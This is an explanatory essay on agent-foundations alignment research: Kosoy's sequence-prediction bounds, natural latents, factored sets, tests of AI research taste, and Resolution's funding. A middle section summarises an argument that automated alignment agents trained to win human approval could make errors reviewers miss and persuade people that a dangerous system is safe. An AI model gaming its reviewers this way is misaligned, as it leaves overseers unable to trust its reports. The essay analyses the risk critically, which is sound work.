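Kosoy's question suited AI agents well. She had already defined both measures, and the answer was a number that anyone with a proof could recognize as correct. Most of the open work in these programmes isn't at that stage. Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment theory, suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

Kosoy, for example, is searching for a measure of complexity. She wants predictors that run efficiently, have strong proven limits on their mistakes, and handle a rich class of sequences. Earlier methods usually meet only two of these requirements. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and deep learning lacks such limits. Some methods based on trees of recent symbols are efficient and have guarantees for random processes, but when the process is deterministic, they can often learn only repeating sequences.

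Whether a predictor can have all three properties depends on what counts as a simple sequence. The definition has to be narrow enough for an efficient predictor to exist, but broad enough for the theorem to be interesting. In *Stringological sequence prediction III*, Kosoy narrowed her definition again to save memory. An AI system could prove bounds for either version, but the proofs wouldn't show which one better matches real-world patterns.

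Wentworth made a similar point about MIRI in 2021. MIRI studied "tiling agents", which make copies of themselves, through proof systems that prove things about their successors, because it wanted to build an AI system with guarantees. Wentworth would have started from evolution, first modelling agents that reproduce exactly, then adding small mutations and comparing the results with real organisms. A theorem prover could work on either version for years, but someone would still have to decide which one is more useful for understanding agents.

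He therefore expects human understanding to remain the bottleneck even if AI systems take over some of the research. This is plausible for definitions, because any number of correct theorems can be proved from a bad definition. But it depends on AI systems remaining worse than people at judging research, and researchers have started to measure how the two compare.

### AI judgment of research

AI agents can already do very well when someone has specified what counts as success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents developed training methods to reduce ten known faults in language models. Their best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests. According to Anthropic, giving the agents human ideas as a starting point didn't improve their results. But a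 benchmark or an automated audit could measure every one of these faults, and the paper warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research.

The ability to judge proposals is harder to test because there are no established correct answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead used the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for experiments, and four researchers scored each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% on judgments they were strongly confident about. The final test kept only the 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, for which estimated human agreement was 77%.

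The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. Guessing at random on 92 pairs would average 50%, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so even this score could be partly luck. Baig and colleagues found that the models' scores ranged from about 41% to 60%, and that Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when allowed more reasoning. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

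These results suggest that models' skill at judging proposals hasn't kept up with their skill at proving theorems, but they are weaker evidence that people judge well. The 77% comes from pairs chosen because researchers had given clear preferences, and it measures agreement, not whether the preferred project would have succeeded. A reader of *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. All the proposals were for experiments, so the test gives little direct evidence about choosing definitions.

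*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares over 90,000 AI-written proposals with what research communities later publish. The proposals fall well short of the communities' taste. The main weakness is in turning a direction into the specific approaches that researchers pursue, more than in finding the direction. By contrast, *TasteVal* (2026) reports that the best model beats human experts at designing experiments once the problem is fixed.

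Judging an AI system's research taste by how closely it matches that of alignment researchers is awkward for agent foundations. Most of these researchers have turned to experiments, so a system that shared their taste perfectly would seldom propose work like Kosoy's or Wentworth's. If these two are right about what the field neglects, they need a system with better judgment than the field's, and a test of agreement with the field can't identify one.

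### Correct proofs and wrong conclusions

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why weak judgment could be dangerous. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to make the next one safe. They argue that the plan could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents have no hidden goals.

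Some researchers distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which experts can reasonably disagree. Proving a theorem is crisp, but deciding what it implies about a real AI system is fuzzy, and people may be systematically bad at it. If so, an agent trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that its reviewers don't notice. Other sciences often correct such mistakes by trying again, but someone who wrongly concludes that a powerful system is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

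Combining results is another fuzzy task. Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that a system is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is at least 5%. AI agents make this worse because they may share training and blind spots.

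Lean catches mistakes in proofs, but it doesn't check whether their assumptions hold in the real world. All of Kosoy's 2026 bounds on sequence prediction assume that the sequence contains no randomness. Proving more theorems under that assumption, even if every proof is machine-checked, would not increase confidence about a noisy world.

Resolution is more hopeful about combining AI with theory. Its founders argue that proofs and experiments filter out different false ideas, so agents that must pass both kinds of test are more likely to make real progress. They accept that their proofs will be about toy models and that even a formal proof will leave room for doubt. They also cite Bowkis and colleagues' concerns and say automation may not work in time.

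The two positions are closer than they seem. Bowkis and colleagues want a way to predict how agents trained on easy-to-check tasks will behave on hard-to-check ones, and they list learning theory among the tools that might help. So people may need some of the theory they hope to automate before they can trust the automation, and that part will need the closest human attention.

### Small groups and newcomers

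How much machine-found proofs help with short timelines depends on how much of the remaining work is proof. Suppose a theory needs 20 more years at the old pace, and half of that time would be spent proving things. If proofs became instant, ten years of work would remain. That would be soon enough for the Forecasting Research Institute's medians but much too late for Legg's. To meet the shorter deadline, AI systems would also have to speed up the choice of definitions, and the evidence that they can do this is weaker than for their other abilities.

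The gain is still large for groups as small as these. CORAL had an answer to Kosoy's question about four months after she published it, without hiring a specialist in combinatorics. She and her colleagues can now find out quickly whether two definitions are equivalent or whether a conjecture is hopeless, so they can try more definitions. Faster answers may also improve their judgment.

But anyone else with access to similar models can do the same. Other people soon improved on Lorell's machine-checked theorem about natural latents. A small group that publishes a precise question can no longer expect to be the first to answer it. Resolution argues that automating research well takes large-scale engineering that small nonprofits find hard, and that AI companies may give their strongest models only to organizations with good security. A large newcomer could then test many more definitions at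 once than Kosoy's group could.

Being overtaken would be a loss mainly to the people who started the work, since it doesn't matter for alignment who finds the right theory. Machine-found proofs are a greater danger to Kosoy's conservative strategy, in which theorists leave the results most useful for building powerful AI until last. The strategy works only if those results are hard for others to find. Once Kosoy has published the definitions and the easier theorems, a company that wants a more capable system could ask its own AI agents to prove the rest.

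## How outsiders judge progress

People who disagree about how much these programmes have achieved are often using different yardsticks. A mathematician might count theorems, while a company that trains language models might ask what it could do differently next month. The main yardsticks are:

- Theorems proved: these are easy to count, and a computer can check them, but a correct theorem may rest on a definition that nobody needs.
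- Stated questions answered: someone fixed the question before knowing the answer, though the group usually chose it.
- Peer-reviewed publication: specialists have looked for errors and novelty, but they may not have asked whether the work helps with alignment.
- Use by people outside the group: somebody with other things to do found the ideas worth their time.
- Tests on trained models: the theory has made contact with the kind of AI that companies build.
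- Effect on deployed AI: a system that people use is different because of the theory.

In *Agent foundations*, Altair describes why such work is hard to classify as either science or mathematics. In the classical picture of science, a theory explains what people have observed and then predicts something new. Mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, which don't have to describe anything real. Researchers in agent foundations want their theorems to describe something real, but the powerful agents they have in mind don't exist yet.

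Three outside sources help apply the yardsticks. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists publications and estimates how many people work in each area. *Learning Theory*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out problems the institute would like researchers to solve. Resolution has judged theory-focused non-profits as a group.

| Yardstick | Learning-theoretic agenda | Natural abstractions | Cartesian frames and finite factored sets |
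|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems proved | Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds and Kosoy's mistake bounds | Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem | Garrabrant's fundamental theorem |
| Stated questions answered | Mayer found the exponent Kosoy had asked about | Lorell proved the conjecture about deterministic latents | Garrabrant and colleagues handled variables that are functions of each other |
| Peer-reviewed publication | Aryal and colleagues presented a workshop paper | Arb Research lists *Natural Latents* without a venue | Arb Research lists *Factored Space Models* without a venue |
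| Use by outsiders | UK AISI based several research questions on Kosoy's ideas | Readers of Lorell's post improved the constant in his theorem | Kumar formalized Cartesian frames for a proof checker |
| Tests on trained models | Aryal and colleagues tested small simulated agents, not large networks | Wentworth told Jenner and colleagues about simple checks on networks that read digits | Garrabrant and colleagues' 2024 paper contains none |
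| Effect on deployed AI | None, by Resolution's verdict on theory non-profits | None that anyone cited when a reader of Wentworth's 2025 update asked for evidence | None, by Resolution's verdict on theory non-profits |

The row on peer review is the least certain. Arb Research lists each paper's title and authors but not where it appeared, so a paper with no venue may still have passed peer review.

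The outsiders in the fourth row mostly checked the mathematics, improved it or asked for more of it. This shows real interest, but none of the three programmes yet has users like the engineers who use information theory to design radio links without caring about the theory for its own sake.

### How many people, and how much money

In its review, Arb Research estimated that in 2025 the learning-theoretic agenda had three full-time staff and natural abstractions had between one and ten. The estimate for natural abstractions covers several people besides Wentworth and Lorell, including Eisenstat. The review has no separate figure for Garrabrant's programme because it lists *Factored Space Models* under natural abstractions, and it gives no estimate for agent foundations.

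The same review estimated that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on adjusting the behaviour of companies' models, and that over 100 test models' capabilities. All these numbers are rough. The compilers aren't specialists in most of the areas and spent about two hours on each entry.

The review also lists four published critiques of natural abstractions, including the 2023 reviews by Jenner and colleagues and by Soares, but only one of the learning-theoretic agenda. Outside opinion of Kosoy's work is therefore based on very few detailed readings. The small number of critiques could mean that the work is sound, or that few people have spent the weeks it takes to follow it.

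According to Kosoy's funding request on Manifund, CORAL's team was Kosoy and Appel, and it had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The request is undated, but its figures may be older than Arb Research's 2025 estimate, which counted three people for the whole agenda.

The money came from five sources:

- the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body
- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
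- the Long-Term Future Fund
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and the winner decides where the money goes

The grants from MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund went to Kosoy personally. Arb Research also lists UK AISI and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving among the agenda's supporters for 2025.

The Manifund appeal to fund a third researcher's salary and costs for about a year raised nothing and attracted no comments. This is weak evidence about the mathematics, since other funders had been paying for the same group's work. Donors on a public website may not have seen the appeal, may have been unable to assess it, or may have expected the existing funders to pay.

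A successful appeal would also have been weak evidence of quality. A grant shows that a funder preferred the work to the alternatives they were considering, and that preference depends on what the alternatives were and how soon the funder expects dangerous AI. MIRI, for example, ended its support for work that it praised. A grant is stronger evidence when the funder has reviewers who can follow the proofs than when one lottery winner makes the decision.

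### Resolution's verdict

Resolution started in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders came from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. Geoffrey Irving was UK AISI's chief scientist, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics, was head of research at Timaeus. Irving wrote in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that Resolution changed its name after two weeks because a formal verification company had launched as Sequent about a month before.

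Resolution's founders wrote that no theory-focused non-profit had yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale, and that the obstacles to doing so within two or three years were immense. They also wrote that most safety research at AI companies had collapsed into "too few total bets", most of them purely empirical.

The first judgment covers Timaeus too, which makes it more credible than a complaint about rivals. Both judgments also support the founders' case for funding a large new organization. But agreement also came from inside the industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies under criticism, welcomed the launch in *Import AI 461*. He thought developers could manage the faults of today's systems by monitoring them, but would need better alignment techniques before AI systems began building large parts of their successors.

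Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to raise $100–150 million at first. It soon secured a larger commitment. In July 2026, Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* reported a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs.

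The base amount of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is by itself 270 times what CORAL spent in a year, though the two aren't directly comparable because Resolution expects to spend heavily on running AI models. The grant shows that a major funder is willing to pay for alignment theory when it comes with engineers and a plan to automate the research. But this was one funder's decision, as Resolution had no other funders when it started.

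Agent foundations had a small place in Resolution's original plan, which named five areas of interest: scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully judge), learning theory, heuristic arguments, game theory, and personas. Agent foundations appeared under game theory, next to mechanism design and the study of players who can read each other's source code. The examples under learning theory were singular learning theory, other theories of deep learning, and computational mechanics. Kosoy's agenda was not among them. But the founders hoped some deep ideas from agent foundations could be applied to existing language models sooner than their inventors intended.

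In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced a group of himself, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, who would soon recruit more people. Garrabrant thus has institutional support again. Gillen includes Cartesian frames, factored space models and infra-Bayesianism in the tradition the team wants to build on.

However, the team's current projects are new. One is about concepts and builds on Eisenstat's theory of condensation. Another is about trust and legitimacy, and a third is a search for better foundations for game theory. Gillen, who helped find the error in Wentworth and Lorell's resampling proof, doesn't mention natural latents.

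Gillen also thinks that this research, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that efforts to delay it are generally more important. MIRI's leaders had a similar view of the timetable when they ended their support. Gillen's team concludes instead that some people should keep developing the knowledge alignment will need, in case there is time to use it.

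Resolution could take on the team without much confidence in it, because the organization is deliberately making many bets, any of which could fail. Its founders know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, so a programme with a modest chance of success can be worth including. Gillen likewise says that joining doesn't mean endorsing everything else Resolution does.

### The comparison with singular learning theory

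Singular learning theory also began as abstract mathematics, but it moved to experiments on large networks. It describes how a model's error, or loss, depends on its adjustable settings, called weights. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures how fast the set of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the allowed loss approaches its minimum. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is w². The weights with a loss below ε form an interval of length 2√ε. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the length is 2ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.0001, these lengths are 0.02 and 0.2. The exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are the learning coefficients. The model with the lower coefficient needs less precise tuning and is in that sense simpler. Nobody can calculate the coefficient exactly for a large language model, but researchers can estimate a local version of it. They start from the trained weights, take small random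 steps that tend to keep the loss low, and measure how much the loss rises on average. The steps use the same kind of calculation as ordinary training, so the method can work on very large networks.

This gave the theory a number that anyone could measure on somebody else's model. Researchers could track it during training to look for sudden changes in what the network had learned. Resolution calls Murfet's programme one of the few in alignment to connect pure theory with practical applications at the billion-parameter scale. In 2025, the wider study of how networks change during training had an estimated 10 to 50 full-time researchers.

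UK AISI treats it as an open question whether the theory's local learning coefficients can predict when a model will become more capable or less honest. Resolution itself says the theory hasn't changed how companies train frontier models. Its founders also say that the theory might show when to intervene in training but not which behaviour to aim for. A programme can therefore do well on the fifth yardstick and still leave much of alignment unsolved.

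To make a similar move, the other programmes would need a quantity that researchers can estimate on real models or data and use to predict something they didn't already know.

Kosoy's proposal is the closest to being tested. A computer can count the LZ77 pieces in any text, so researchers could already run the training experiment she suggests. Small networks would be enough for a first attempt. The weakness is that a little randomness inflates the count without making the underlying pattern much harder for a network to learn.

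Wentworth and Lorell's errors are also defined for trained networks. The two observations could be the left and right halves of a picture, and the candidate latent could be a feature inside an image-recognition network. Researchers would check whether each half alone reveals the feature, and whether the halves have anything else in common once the feature is known. They can routinely do the first check by training a small probe, but the second is much harder because measuring all the information that two large images share takes an enormous amount of data. A failure could also mean only that the researchers had chosen the wrong observations.

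Finite factored sets are the furthest from practical use, because researchers can't read a factor from a network's weights. A method based on them would also have to do noticeably better than causal abstraction, which interpretability researchers already use.

### What funders and companies recommend

Public funders' lists treat the three programmes very differently. UK AISI's list for learning theory contains several of Kosoy's problems:

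- Find a language for hypotheses, such as her "string machines", in which a computer can plan optimally in a reasonable time.
- Extend ambiguous online learning to deep networks, and see whether the resulting measure of difficulty predicts how well a model resists attempts to get round its safeguards.
- Prove that infra-Bayesian or similar learners settle into stable behaviour when they repeatedly meet new opponents.
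- Use her "clone law", a proposal from her 2023 overview, to detect when two parts of a network begin to model each other as agents with private goals.
- Find an algorithm with low regret in environments that contain traps, even if none of its hypotheses is true.

The last problem shows how far such requests can be from a solution. A trap is a situation that the learner can never leave. Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and the other leads to nothing forever, and the learner has no clue which is which. Whatever it does, some arrangement of the doors gives it at least a 50% chance of choosing the wrong one. In that arrangement, its expected regret over N rounds is at least N/2, so expected regret per round never falls below 1/2. Any useful theorem must therefore assume something more, such as a safe way to get advice before opening a door.

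The list cites Garrabrant and Demski's work on embedded agency, but not natural latents or finite factored sets. The omission is only weak evidence against those two theories, because learning theory is one of several areas in the institute's programme and neither theory is mainly about learning.

Inclusion in UK AISI's programme doesn't show that Kosoy's agenda has become mainstream either, because the institute says it deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community underrates. The apparent endorsements of alignment theory by UK AISI and Resolution are also not independent, since some members of the institute's alignment team, which ran the programme, then founded Resolution.

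UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces the programme's first 60 grants and puts total funding at £27 million. Some of this comes from OpenAI. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* commits $7.5 million and explains that the company wants to support independent research and conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside frontier laboratories. Because the fund has a broad remit, OpenAI's contribution is not a judgment on Kosoy's theorems.

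None of the three programmes appears in Anthropic's 2025 *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*. Its topics include measuring models' capabilities and alignment, understanding how models reason, monitoring them for harmful actions, and supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Anthropic calls the list a "tasting menu" and says it isn't comprehensive. Anthropic also starts by asking what research people can do today that AI developers will find useful for their future systems, so a theory that might take decades to finish would rarely qualify, however good it was.

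### Judging a theory before anyone uses it

Proponents answer that it is too early to judge their work by its uses. Gillen argues that engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they have never seen and design for them, and that AI lacks this basic ability. Agent foundations is meant to supply it. If so, the lack of this ability in today's systems is the problem the research is trying to solve, not evidence that the research has failed.

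A critic commenting on Altair's essay objected that people remember the pure mathematics that later turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. The critic added that researchers don't have to wait for superintelligence, because today's language models already behave somewhat like agents and are easy to experiment on. If a theory of agents explains nothing about these models or about people, the critic saw no reason to expect it to fit the first powerful AI systems, which will probably be just as messy.

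Someone replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that many basic scientific ideas began as pure thought, including Turing's account of computation and Einstein's account of simultaneity. The critic answered that such ideas lasted because people compared them with observations and discarded the ones that didn't fit.

The history of singular learning theory gives the proponents some support. Sumio Watanabe published the main book on it in 2009, but the work on local learning coefficients that UK AISI cites dates from 2023 and later. For more than a decade, anyone who judged the theory by tests on large networks would have given it no credit. But this is only one example, and it comes to mind because the theory succeeded. A similar delay would be too long if powerful AI arrives in the next few years.

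The claim that it is "too early to judge" a programme fits every outcome. A proponent could make it testable by naming in advance an intermediate result, a date, and what they would conclude if the result didn't arrive by then. Wentworth's five-year forecast from 2021 came close to this, though he later nearly gave up hope that the field would meet it. Kosoy has published an ordered list of steps without dates. She could, for example, set a deadline for finding an efficient algorithm that handles noise, and predict how much more easily networks should learn low-complexity sequences.

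A test of natural latents would need a control, since networks that all represent the temperature of a simulated gas might do so only because temperature is useful for the task. Researchers could choose two equally useful variables, only one of which is a natural latent, and predict that the networks will represent that one more consistently. For factored sets, they could generate 1,000 noisy observations from a system whose order in time they know, such as the faulty telegraph line, and see whether a method based on the theory recovers the order more reliably than standard causal methods do.

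Failing such a test would count against the claim that a theorem describes how real agents learn, but it wouldn't make the theorem false. Outsiders now have the most trouble assessing that claim about real agents.
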